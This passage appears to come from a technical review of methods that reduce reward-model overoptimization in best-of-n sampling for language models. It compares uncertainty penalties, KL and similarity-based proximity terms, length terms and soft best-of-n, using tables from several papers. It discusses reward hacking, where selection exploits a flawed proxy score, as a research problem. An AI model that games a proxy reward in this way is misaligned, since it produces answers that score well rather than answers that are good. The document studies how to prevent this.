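The penalty alone did best on both, so adding the reward model's score made selection worse. Used alone, the penalty selects the candidate whose inner-layer features are easiest to predict. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model relies on superficial signs of quality when problems are much harder than those in its training data. These results show that typicality was a better guide than OASST's score, but they don't show that the penalty identified the specific answers OASST had overrated.

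OASST may be easy to improve on. Huang and colleagues compared the scores that four reward models gave to correct and incorrect answers to one GSM8K problem, and ARMO-RM separated them far better than the other three, which included OASST. Yu and colleagues chose OASST because it did better than two newer reward models of similar size. With a reward model as good as ARMO-RM, the penalty would probably have less decline to prevent and more useful information to override.

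Part of the gain on GSM8K may also come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number on a line with a particular marker. In one example, the solution that OASST scored highest among 1,000 was long, incorrect and missing that line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted solution rose from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but some ignore the format, and that the penalty filters these out. A one-line program could do the same with almost no computation. The paper doesn't compare the penalty with such a program, so it is unclear how much of the 3.3-point gain would remain if badly formatted answers were removed first.

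### Varying the penalty and the target

In a separate GSM8K experiment, Yu and colleagues varied the weight w of the penalty from 0 (proxy score only) to 1 (penalty only). If they selected responses by (1 − w)r(y) − wu(y), then w = 0.8 corresponds to λ = 4. They also replaced the reward model's inner layer with a network with random weights, as in random network distillation, a curiosity method. The table gives accuracy in percent.

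| Target and n | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's inner layer, best n | 78.9 | 79.5 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| Reward model's inner layer, n = 512 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| Random network, best n | 78.9 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Random network, n = 512 | 71.2 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 74.9 | 72.9 |

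A weak penalty gave little protection, but any weight of 0.6 or more removed most of the decline. The paper's appendix gives both 0.2 and 0.8 as the setting for the main experiments, but only 0.8 fits the results. On GSM8K, the exact weight mattered little once it reached 0.6. It mattered more on the other two benchmarks, where the penalty alone beat the combination. A developer needs labelled answers from the task to find the right weight, and could use the same labels to choose n.

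The random target made the peak worse at every weight. Yu and colleagues conclude that the target has to represent features that matter for the task. A random network responds to all differences between answers, including irrelevant ones, so a large error is weak evidence that an answer is unlike the reward model's training data.

A more accurate predictor did not help either. When P copied the target network's architecture, its average error fell to 0.127, about half that of simpler predictors, but accuracy at n = 512 was 78.4% to 80.2%, versus 81.3% to 82.2% with the simpler ones. If a predictor is also accurate on strange answers, its error on them is low and can't be used to flag them. Deeper targets seemed to help, with final accuracy rising from 77% with two layers to 84% with ten, but this test used only 100 problems.

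### A theorem in a linear model

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a deliberately simple setting. Each answer is a list of d numerical features, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. A few directions in this space are familiar and the rest are unfamiliar. True quality is a linear function of the familiar part only. The reward model is linear too and matches true quality exactly on the familiar part, but it also responds to the unfamiliar part $y_\perp$:

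$$r(y) = q(y) + \langle \theta_\perp, y_\perp\rangle .$$

The predictor learns from examples that lie entirely in the familiar directions until it matches the target there. If the networks are wide enough, its error on any other answer is then roughly proportional to the length of $y_\perp$. When λ is of the same order as the length of $\theta_\perp$, caution's advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln n}$, and the gap in quality between the answer it selects and the best candidate becomes negligible compared with the best candidate's quality.

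The earlier example with normal true quality X and normal error Z is the smallest case of this model, with one familiar and one unfamiliar direction. At n = 1,000, ordinary best-of-n reached a true quality of 2.29, compared with 3.24 for a perfect scorer. Subtracting |Z| turns the selection score into X + Z − |Z|, which equals X whenever Z is positive, so positive errors no longer raise an answer's score. True quality then rises to about 3.1.

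In this theoretical model, ordinary best-of-n never gets worse as n grows, so the theorem shows that caution can improve faster with n, not that it prevents a decline. The theorem also uses a random target network, the kind that performed poorly in the experiments, and the error itself rather than the squared error. Its most important assumption is that unfamiliar features never contribute to true quality.

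### Error bars from the training data

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to measure how well the preference data determine an answer's score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues did this in 2024 using only the reward model's last layer. That layer turns a list of features e(y) into a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Their uncertainty estimate is

$$u(y) = b\,\sqrt{e(y)^{\top} M^{-1} e(y)},\qquad M = \rho I + \sum_{i} e(y_i)\,e(y_i)^{\top},$$

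where the sum runs over all preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, b is a constant and ρ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. M records how much evidence the data contain about each direction in feature space. Suppose it is 10,000 in one direction and 100 in another. Two answers with features of length 1 in these directions have uncertainties of b/100 and b/10, so the reward model is ten times less certain about the second.

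The estimate takes little computation. A developer computes the inverse once, and each answer then takes about d² multiplications for d features, or 17 million for d = 4,096, far fewer than a pass through the reward model. The method requires the preference data, which the reward model's publisher may not have released, and the theory behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network. Zhang, Ton and colleagues designed the estimate for reinforcement learning and didn't use it for best-of-n. In a test with known true rewards, it tracked the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward.

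Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, did test error bars in best-of-n. They trained a reward model with a low-rank adapter and then measured the curvature of the training loss around the final adapter weights. Where the loss rises steeply, the data determine the weights closely; where it is flat, many other values would fit almost as well. Inverting the curvature matrix gives an approximate covariance Σ for the weights, and if g(y) is the gradient of the score with respect to them, the variance of the score is

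$$\Lambda(y) = g(y)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,g(y).$$

The last-layer estimate has the same form, because the gradient of the score with respect to the last layer's weights is simply e(y).

The experiment largely followed that of Coste and colleagues, with n again up to 12,500 and a 70-million-parameter proxy. With the proxy alone, the gold score eventually fell. Subtracting a multiple of either Λ or its square root improved the gold score considerably, and Λ perhaps did slightly better at smaller n. An ensemble did much better than the single proxy, and adding error bars to the ensemble improved it further. The paper shows these results only as curves, for one very small proxy.

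Some reward models represent uncertainty by outputting a distribution of scores instead of one number. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains such a model on ordinary preference data and derives each answer's uncertainty from how much its score distribution overlaps with others. Penalizing this uncertainty reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning. There is less evidence on best-of-n. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reports that an earlier design, which combined distributional outputs with an ensemble, improved best-of-n results.

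Such a distribution can describe two kinds of uncertainty. If annotators split evenly over two styles of answer, the score is uncertain because people disagree, and more data wouldn't change that. If the training data contain nothing like the answer, the score is uncertain because the reward model lacks knowledge. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) considers estimates of the second kind generally more robust on unfamiliar answers. Best-of-n also needs estimates of this kind, because when the goal is average quality, an answer that divides opinion shouldn't be penalized if its average is well known.

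*RewardUQ* (2026) uses the same tests to compare several ways of producing error bars for reward scores. It measures how often the intervals for two answers don't overlap, and how often the reward model is wrong about which answer is better even when they don't. The reward model's size and the model it was initialized from affected the results most, and most earlier work would probably have done better by starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards. These tests used pairs of answers from preference data, so they don't show whether the intervals are reliable for the top-scoring answer out of 512.

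None of these uncertainty estimates can detect a consistent bias in the preference data. If annotators always favour long answers, the data determine the weight on length precisely, so the estimated uncertainty for a padded answer is low.

### Rare but excellent answers

An unusual answer may score highly because the reward model is wrong or because the answer is exceptionally good. The penalty lowers its score either way, which could defeat the purpose of drawing many answers.

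The normal example shows how large the loss can be. If the proxy score is still X + Z but the unfamiliar part Z is real quality, the proxy is perfect. At n = 1,000, ordinary best-of-n then reaches a true quality of 4.58, but with the penalty |Z| it reaches only about 3.8, because a larger positive Z no longer improves an answer's chances. When Z was an error, the same penalty raised true quality from 2.29 to 3.1. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so in this example the penalty helps on average only if unusual features are more often misleading than valuable. The proxy scores and penalties are identical in both cases, so a developer would need true scores to tell which case applies.

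Yu and colleagues' experiments can't show whether caution rejects answers that are good because they are unusual, since an answer to a mathematics problem is either correct or not, and no rare answer is better than an ordinary correct one. They argue that caution is less restrictive than methods that apply pessimism to the whole distribution of selected answers, because it penalizes only answers with unusual reward-model features. This is plausible for a correct solution with an uncommon final number but a familiar layout, but caution may still penalize a poem or proof that is good because it is different.

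Zhang, Ton and colleagues have a different objection to penalizing each answer separately. Such a penalty assumes the least favourable reward-model weights for each answer, but the model has only one set of weights, so it can't be wrong in all these ways at once. They prove that their training method, which assumes a single least favourable set of weights for all answers together, is less pessimistic.

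In experiments with four reward models and n up to 1,024, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, tested a pessimistic method that works on the whole distribution rather than on individual answers. On GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, it avoided the decline of ordinary best-of-n, but too much pessimism made it stop improving early and miss gains where the proxy was reliable. They instead set the degree of pessimism for each prompt from the highest proxy scores among its candidates, with more pessimism when many candidates score near the maximum and less when high scores are rare. This reached higher peaks than the fixed pessimistic method and also avoided the decline.

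However, the two versions of the normal example produce the same proxy scores, so Hsu and colleagues' method would choose the same degree of pessimism for both, even though only one needs a penalty. Its estimate is also noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates.

There is less reason to penalize uncertainty when selected outputs can be checked easily and reliably. *PRISM* (2026) uses an ensemble to choose which rewritten chip designs to send to a slower tool that measures their actual performance. It adds a multiple of the ensemble's uncertainty to the predicted reward, as curiosity-driven exploration does. If an unusual design turns out to be bad, the measurement will show it and only one evaluation is wasted. A chatbot that sends the selected answer straight to its user has no such check, so a penalty is easier to justify there.

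## Preferring answers typical of the reference model

To detect unusual answers, Yu and colleagues had to train a second network. A developer can also do this without training anything, because the reference model's own answers show what is usual. The selection score is then

$$r(y) + \beta\,t(y),$$

where r(y) is the proxy score, t(y) measures how typical answer y is of the reference model, and β sets how much typicality counts. Researchers call such a term a proximity penalty, since rewarding typical answers has the same effect on the ranking as penalizing atypical ones. With β = 0 this is ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large β the reward model no longer matters.

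The idea of preferring typical answers comes from the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, lowering n also keeps the selected answers close to the reference model, but it discards good candidates. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping all n candidates and adding a term to each one's score that favors closeness to the reference model. They tried two measures of typicality: the answer's log-probability under the reference model and its average similarity to the other candidates. Both measures score answers individually, whereas the chi-squared penalty limits how far the whole distribution of selected answers can move.

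### The log-probability form

A policy that always returns answer y has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ from the reference model, because it makes y $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ times as likely. Subtracting β times this divergence from the proxy score gives KL-regularized best-of-n, which returns the candidate with the highest value of

$$r(y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

The reference model already computes these probabilities as it writes the answers, so the term takes almost no extra compute if the developer can access them.

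The log-probability bonus works like a lower sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a low temperature favours likely text. Wang and colleagues prove the equivalence for an idealized version of the method. Suppose a developer wants the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\gamma\,\big(r(y)+\beta\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

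where a larger γ means stricter selection. The KL divergence contains another $\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so together the two terms give it a weight of 1 + γβ. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\gamma\beta}\; e^{\gamma r(y)} .$$

A developer would get the same policy by lowering the reference model's temperature to 1/(1 + γβ) and then using the proxy score alone. With γβ = 1, the temperature is 0.5, and an answer that was ten times as likely as another becomes a hundred times as likely before the reward has any effect. This temperature applies to whole answers, so its effect is similar but not identical to that of the usual temperature setting, which applies to each token in turn.

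The bonus strongly favours short answers, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and every token lowers it. If each token has a probability of one half, a 20-token answer has a log-probability of about −14 and a 200-token answer about −139. With β = 0.1, the bonus gives the short answer a 12.5-point advantage. Among answers of equal length, the bonus favours more predictable wording, often stock phrases.

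*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measured how serious this is for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On three sets of prompts, the correlation between an answer's length and its probability was between −0.85 and −0.92. The correlation between probability and gold score was −0.22, 0.09 and −0.10. Log-probability therefore mostly measured brevity and was a very poor guide to quality. Dividing it by the number of tokens, as Wang and colleagues did on GSM8K, reduces the preference for short answers but not the preference for predictable wording.

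### The similarity form

The other measure comes from minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a method used in machine translation. MBR decoding treats every candidate as a possible correct answer and returns the one that is most similar to all of them on average. Jinnai and colleagues add this average to the proxy score and call the result MBR-BoN. It returns the candidate with the highest value of

$$r(y) + \beta\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{sim}(y,y_j).$$

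A small separate network turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The sum includes y's similarity to itself, but this is 1 for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. MBR-BoN needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with a reference model whose probabilities are hidden.

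Average similarity measures closeness to the reference model in terms of the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work it takes to turn one probability distribution into another, where moving an amount of probability from one answer to another costs that amount times their dissimilarity. Let the n candidates represent the reference model, each with probability 1/n. A policy that always returns y puts probability 1 on y. There is only one way to turn the first distribution into the second, which is to move every candidate's share to y. The distance is therefore

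$$W(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(y,y_j)\big) = 1 - \text{average similarity}.$$

Adding β times the average similarity thus gives the same ranking as subtracting β times the Wasserstein distance.

There is also a geometric interpretation. If every embedding e(y) has length 1 and $\bar e$ is the candidates' mean embedding, the average similarity is the dot product $e(y)\cdot\bar e$, and

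$$\lVert e(y)-\bar e\rVert^2 = 1+\lVert\bar e\rVert^2-2\,e(y)\cdot\bar e .$$

MBR-BoN therefore favours candidates close to the centre of the embeddings. Jinnai and colleagues computed each answer's distance from the centre along the ten main directions of variation. On helpfulness prompts, this distance had a correlation of −0.84 with average similarity. On a different set of instructions, the distance was almost uncorrelated with log-probability (0.08).

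### The five-answer example with similarities

In the earlier five-answer example, model 1 overrated answer B, and all three reward models overrated answer C. Suppose the average similarities are as follows, again with invented numbers:

| Answer | True quality | Average similarity | Model 1 | Model 1, β = 5 | Model 1, β = 20 | Mean of three models | Mean, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
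| A | 0.6 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 5.50 | 16.0 | 2.00 | 3.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.45 | 3.4 | 5.65 | 12.4 | 2.40 | 3.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.30 | 2.9 | 4.40 | 8.9 | 2.90 | 3.50 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.68 | 2.3 | 5.70 | 15.9 | 2.30 | 3.66 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 4.30 | 14.2 | 1.10 | 2.42 |

With model 1 alone, B wins until β reaches about 4.8, because model 1 scores it so highly. D, the best answer, wins from there up to β = 15, and above that A wins because it is the most typical. With the mean of the three models, C leads at first, but it is the least typical answer, so D overtakes it at β = 1.6 and stays ahead until 15.

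The two remedies address different errors. Averaging removes much of B's advantage. The similarity term lowers C's rank because it doesn't depend on the models' scores. Using both widens the range of β values that select the best answer.

The similarity term fails when the wrong answer is the typical one. If C were as typical as D, it would beat D at every β. This could happen if the reference model often pads its answers and the reward models favour padding. The term can also exclude a good but unusual answer. If D's average similarity were 0.35 instead of 0.68, it would not win at any β, whether scored by model 1 or by the mean. Because average similarity can't exceed 1, an ordinary β gives little protection against the very large errors that a heavy-tailed distribution can produce.

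### What Jinnai and colleagues measured

Jinnai and colleagues tested MBR-BoN on the 805 evaluation instructions of AlpacaFarm and on hh-rlhf, an Anthropic conversation dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. On AlpacaFarm, they drew up to 128 answers per instruction from each of two reference models, Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Dolly (3 billion). They selected answers with one of three open reward models (OASST, SHP-Large or SHP-XL) and used the other two, along with PairRM, as gold reward models.

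With Mistral and n = 128, MBR-BoN reached higher gold scores than best-of-n for every pair of reward models except SHP-Large with SHP-XL. Those two models were trained on the same data, their rankings of the candidates had a correlation of 0.66, and the best β for the pair was close to 0. SHP-Large's rankings correlated much less with those of OASST (0.29) and PairRM (0.20), and the best β for those pairs was between 0.1 and 1. MBR-BoN also generally beat pure MBR decoding, which ignores the reward model. The paper shows most of these gains only as curves, so they are hard to state as single numbers.

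Another experiment links the gain more directly to overoptimization. Jinnai and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter proxies on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 comparisons, and a 2.8-billion-parameter gold reward model on all 9,600. The proxies' rank correlations with the gold model were only 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36. Under ordinary best-of-n, the gold score rose with n and then fell. MBR-BoN's advantage over best-of-n was largest when n was large and the proxy was inaccurate. With a proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons without label noise, the two methods performed about equally well.

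This is how a remedy for overoptimization should behave. However, where n was already so large that ordinary best-of-n had begun to get worse, a smaller n would also have recovered part of the difference.

MBR-BoN was less sensitive to β than the log-probability form was. Jinnai and colleagues varied the number of prompts used to choose β from 10 to 1,000, and MBR-BoN beat best-of-n even with 10. The developer still needs gold scores for the answers to those prompts. MBR-BoN added little computation, since comparing the 128 candidates with one another took 2 seconds, while writing them took 134.

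The log-probability form did worse. In the first version of their paper, Jinnai and colleagues reported that it beat best-of-n when the proxy and gold models disagreed and β was well chosen. In the revised version, presented at NAACL 2025, they described its overall improvement as marginal.

They also used MBR-BoN to create training data. For each instruction, they paired the answer MBR-BoN selected with the candidate that had the lowest proxy score, and trained language models to prefer the selected answer. With a moderate β, these models outperformed models trained on ordinary best-of-n choices, according to both a gold reward model and GPT-4o.

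### Protection against a worst-case reward

Ichihara and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why proximity penalties might help. They imagine an adversary who knows the developer's policy and can change the proxy scores within limits. A cautious developer chooses the policy that does best under the worst permitted change.

For the KL penalty, they apply an existing theorem from reinforcement learning. Let Δ(y) be the amount the adversary subtracts from the score of y. Then

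$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta], \qquad\text{where}\quad \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\le 1 .$$

No term of this sum can exceed 1, so the adversary can subtract at most $\beta\ln(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ from any answer's score. With β = 1, this is 2.3 points for an answer with probability one in ten and 13.8 points for an answer with probability one in a million. A policy that always returns y is therefore guaranteed a reward of $r(y)+\beta\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, which is the score of y in KL-regularized best-of-n. The penalty is the right size if the reward model's possible error grows as an answer becomes less probable.

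The similarity form corresponds to a different assumption, that similar answers have similar errors. Specifically, the errors on two answers differ by at most β times the answers' dissimilarity. Averaging this limit over all candidates shows that the reward model can overrate y, relative to the average candidate, by at most βW(y), which is the amount MBR-BoN subtracts.

Ichihara and colleagues also state in their theorem that the penalty equals the worst case. Their proof requires a dissimilarity that obeys the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Cosine dissimilarity doesn't obey it. Two embeddings at right angles have a dissimilarity of 1, but the two steps through the embedding halfway between them total only 0.59. The limit on overrating still holds, but MBR-BoN may subtract more than the worst case requires.

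It is unknown whether real reward models meet either assumption, and Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check. The similarity assumption can fail in mathematics, where two solutions that differ only in the final number can have nearly identical embeddings even though one is right and the other wrong. If the reward model scores both highly, its error is much larger on the wrong one.

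The theorems cover policies that choose at random, so Ichihara and colleagues also defined a stochastic variant of each method. The stochastic KL variant draws a candidate with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The reference model already samples the candidates in proportion to their probabilities, so this formula counts those probabilities twice and again favours short answers.

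The stochastic similarity variant chooses the distribution over candidates with the highest expected proxy score minus β times its Wasserstein distance from the reference model. This is equivalent to drawing one candidate y′ at random and then returning the candidate y with the highest value of

$$r(y) - \beta\,\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(y,y')\big).$$

As β grows, this variant increasingly returns the random candidate itself, so a large β removes the benefit of selection. MBR-BoN instead moves towards the most central candidate.

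### Which variants beat best-of-n

Ichihara and colleagues compared all these methods using 128 answers per prompt from Mistral. They tested five reward models on AlpacaFarm and on 1,000 prompts from each part of hh-rlhf. A sixth model, Eurus-RM-7B, served as the gold reward model. For each combination of method, reward model and data, they used 1,000 other prompts to choose β from values between 0.0001 and 20.

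The table gives the share of prompts on which each method's answer had a higher gold score than the answer from ordinary best-of-n, with ties counting as half. A value above 50% means the method beat best-of-n. "Agreement" is the rank correlation between the proxy and gold scores.

| Data | Reward model | Agreement | Random answer | KL-regularized | MBR-BoN | Length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
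| AlpacaFarm | OASST | 0.39 | 20.5% | 47.7% | 50.6% | 52.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | SHP-Large | 0.29 | 30.3% | 26.4% | 50.2% | 50.3% |
| AlpacaFarm | SHP-XL | 0.35 | 29.4% | 26.2% | 49.0% | 50.2% |
| AlpacaFarm | PairRM | 0.33 | 27.1% | 50.0% | 50.7% | 50.1% |
| AlpacaFarm | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 3.0% | 48.6% | 49.9% | 50.8% |
| Harmlessness | OASST | 0.37 | 26.7% | 48.2% | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| Harmlessness | SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7% | 46.9% | 62.2% | 54.8% |
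| Harmlessness | SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3% | 40.4% | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| Harmlessness | PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmlessness | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1% | 47.4% | 49.9% | 51.6% |
| Helpfulness | OASST | 0.39 | 23.6% | 44.9% | 52.5% | 52.7% |
| Helpfulness | SHP-Large | 0.38 | 23.7% | 19.9% | 52.4% | 49.9% |
| Helpfulness | SHP-XL | 0.50 | 15.1% | 13.9% | 50.1% | 50.8% |
| Helpfulness | PairRM | 0.34 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
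| Helpfulness | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.8% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 50.2% |

MBR-BoN clearly beat best-of-n only on Harmlessness with the two SHP models, whose scores barely agreed with the gold model's. With SHP-Large, a random answer beat best-of-128 in more than half of comparisons, so 128 candidates were too many for this reward model. MBR-BoN probably did more than avoid this problem, since it beat best-of-128 in 62.2% of comparisons, while MBR decoding without the reward model did so in 57.4%.

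The other win rates for MBR-BoN are between 49.0% and 52.5%. If two equally good methods chose different answers on all 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. The error is smaller when the methods often choose the same answer, so some of these small gains may be real. With RM-Mistral-7B, the most accurate proxy, MBR-BoN produced no gain and at most a very small loss.

Low agreement seems necessary but not sufficient for a large gain. SHP-Large agreed less with the gold model on AlpacaFarm than on Helpfulness, yet MBR-BoN's win rate was 50.2% on AlpacaFarm and 52.4% on Helpfulness. The experiment also shows that a developer can't reuse β across reward models. On AlpacaFarm, the chosen value was 20 for OASST and 0.5 for SHP-Large. Part of this difference may come from the scales of the scores, because β must double if every proxy score doubles.

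KL-regularized best-of-n never beat the ordinary method. The search chose β = 0.0001, the weakest penalty available, in all 15 cases. With the SHP models, the method still did worse than a random answer on all three datasets, probably because the highest SHP scores are very close together. At this β, the 20-token answer in the earlier example would still be 0.0125 points ahead of the 200-token one, which could be enough to decide between nearly equal scores.

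Randomizing the choice didn't help either. The stochastic similarity variant won between 49.5% and 51.2% of comparisons, so it performed about the same as ordinary best-of-n. The stochastic KL variant won between 1.4% and 42.3%, often less than a random answer did. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the reward models' errors exceeded the theorem's limits and that the reference model's probabilities predicted quality poorly.

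The results for the stochastic KL variant are hard to reconcile with its definition, though. As β approaches zero, it should behave like ordinary best-of-n and win about half of all comparisons. But in 11 of the 15 cases, the search chose β = 20, the largest value available, and Ichihara and colleagues suspect that higher values would do better. One possible explanation is that the code multiplied the reward by β where the formula divides by it. If so, the win rates were low because selection was too weak, and they are poor evidence against the variant as defined.

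### A simple length term

Ichihara and colleagues also tested a much simpler term. Their length-penalized best-of-n returns the candidate with the highest value of

$$r(y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|},$$

where |y| is the number of tokens. Despite its name, it penalizes short answers. With β = 20, a 10-token answer loses 2 points, a 100-token answer 0.2 and a 200-token answer 0.1. The term therefore lowers the rank of very short answers and hardly distinguishes between long ones. It needs no embeddings, probabilities or comparisons between candidates.

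The length term did as well as MBR-BoN on most of the data, with a higher win rate in 9 of the 15 cases, a lower one in 5, and one tie. MBR-BoN led by more than 2.5 points only on Harmlessness with the SHP models. The length term beat ordinary best-of-n in 12 cases and tied in 2. It did negligibly worse in the remaining case, Helpfulness with SHP-Large, where its win rate was 49.9%, although Ichihara and colleagues write that it never did worse.

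This raises doubts about why MBR-BoN helps. Ichihara and colleagues derive the length term by rewarding distance from a distribution that favours short answers, whereas a proximity penalty usually rewards closeness. The reference model's own probabilities also favour short answers, so the length term pushes selection in the opposite direction from the log-probability bonus. MBR-BoN and the length term may both work partly by rejecting the same few candidates, such as very short answers that differ in content from all the others. If so, a developer could get much of the benefit of MBR-BoN by filtering out such answers.

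Length helped where it provided information that the reward model lacked. Among the five candidates that OASST scored highest for a prompt, the correlation between length and gold score was 0.24 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 among all candidates. The length term gained about 2 points or more with OASST on all three datasets. Among SHP-Large's top five on AlpacaFarm and Helpfulness, the correlation was −0.04, and the term made almost no difference there.

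These gains also depend on how the gold reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scores long answers. If it overrates them, as reward models often do, part of the length term's advantage comes from exploiting that bias. This objection applies less to the Harmlessness results for MBR-BoN, where MBR-BoN beat a term that rewards length directly.

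## Softening the choice among high-scoring answers

Proximity penalties change the order of the candidates. Another remedy keeps the reward model's order but follows it less strictly. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates, scores them, and then picks one at random, with candidate i having the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}},$$

where $r_i$ is its proxy score and λ is the strength of selection. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, so the result is an ordinary draw from the reference model. As λ grows, the highest-scoring candidate takes all the probability, and the method becomes best-of-n. In between, a candidate that scores one point more than another is $e^{\lambda}$ times as likely to win. The method needs no further model and almost no extra computation.

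*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) mentions an equivalent procedure that adds independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, scaled by 1/λ, to every score and returns the candidate with the highest total. The noise prevents an overrated answer from winning every time, but it does the same to an answer that deserves its high score.

Soft best-of-n uses only the proxy scores, so it can't identify an overrated answer. In the five-answer example with model 1's scores, best-of-n returns B, which has a true quality of 0.3. Soft best-of-n averages 0.40 at λ = 1 and 0.48 at λ = 0, which is the mean of the five answers. At λ = 1, it picks D, the best answer, only 15% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. Softening only moves the result towards the mean, whereas a similarity term could make D the winner.

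The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. Khalaf et al. and Aminian et al. therefore replace each score with its percentile among the reference model's answers. This also prevents a single very high score from taking nearly all the probability. With percentiles, λ = 4.5 and 64 candidates, the top candidate is chosen only about 7% of the time, and the method behaves similarly to choosing uniformly from a top fraction of the candidates.

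### The policy that soft best-of-n approximates

The exponential weights come from maximizing the KL-penalized objective of the previous section, here without its log-probability bonus:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The solution is the tilted policy, which gives answer y a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}$. No other policy reaches the same average proxy score with less KL divergence. Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so soft best-of-n sums over n candidates instead. The reference model already generates these candidates in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so their weights need only the factor $e^{\lambda r}$. The stochastic KL variant that Ichihara and colleagues tested counted $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ twice, and soft best-of-n avoids this.

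Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, prove how close the approximation is. Write $\pi_\lambda$ for the tilted policy and $\pi_{n,\lambda}$ for soft best-of-n. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{n,\lambda}) \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1+\frac{V}{n}\right), \qquad V=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{\lambda r})}{\big(\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r}]\big)^2},$$

with both moments taken over the reference model's answers. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n once n is large. With percentile scores and λ = 4.5, V is 1.3, so 64 candidates keep the divergence below 0.02 nats. For scores between 0 and 1, V can be as large as $\sinh^2(\lambda/2)$, which is roughly $e^{\lambda}/4$ for large λ. A sharp tilted policy may therefore need exponentially many candidates, because it concentrates on rare answers that a small sample would miss.

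A small example contradicts Verdun and colleagues' further claim that no rate faster than 1/n is possible in general. In this example, two equally likely answers have weights $e^{\lambda r}$ of 1 and 3, so the tilted policy returns the better one 75% of the time. Soft best-of-n returns it 50%, 62.5% and 69.4% of the time with one, two and four candidates, and the divergence falls from 0.131 to 0.035 and then to 0.008. Each doubling of n divides the divergence by about four, so it shrinks like 1/n².

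The softened choice also limits how much selection pressure can grow with n. Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as under the reference model. With scores between 0 and 1, a step in Aminian and colleagues' proof limits this factor for soft best-of-n to

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\lambda}},$$

which never exceeds $e^{\lambda}$. At a fixed λ, a developer can therefore keep adding candidates without pushing selection ever further into the extreme scores.

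### The rank example with a softened choice

In the rank example, true quality equals the percentile u up to 0.95 and is 0 above it. With a very large n, soft best-of-n selects an answer at percentile u with density $\lambda e^{\lambda u}/(e^{\lambda}-1)$. Expected true quality is then

$$\frac{(0.95-1/\lambda)\,e^{0.95\lambda}+1/\lambda}{e^{\lambda}-1}.$$

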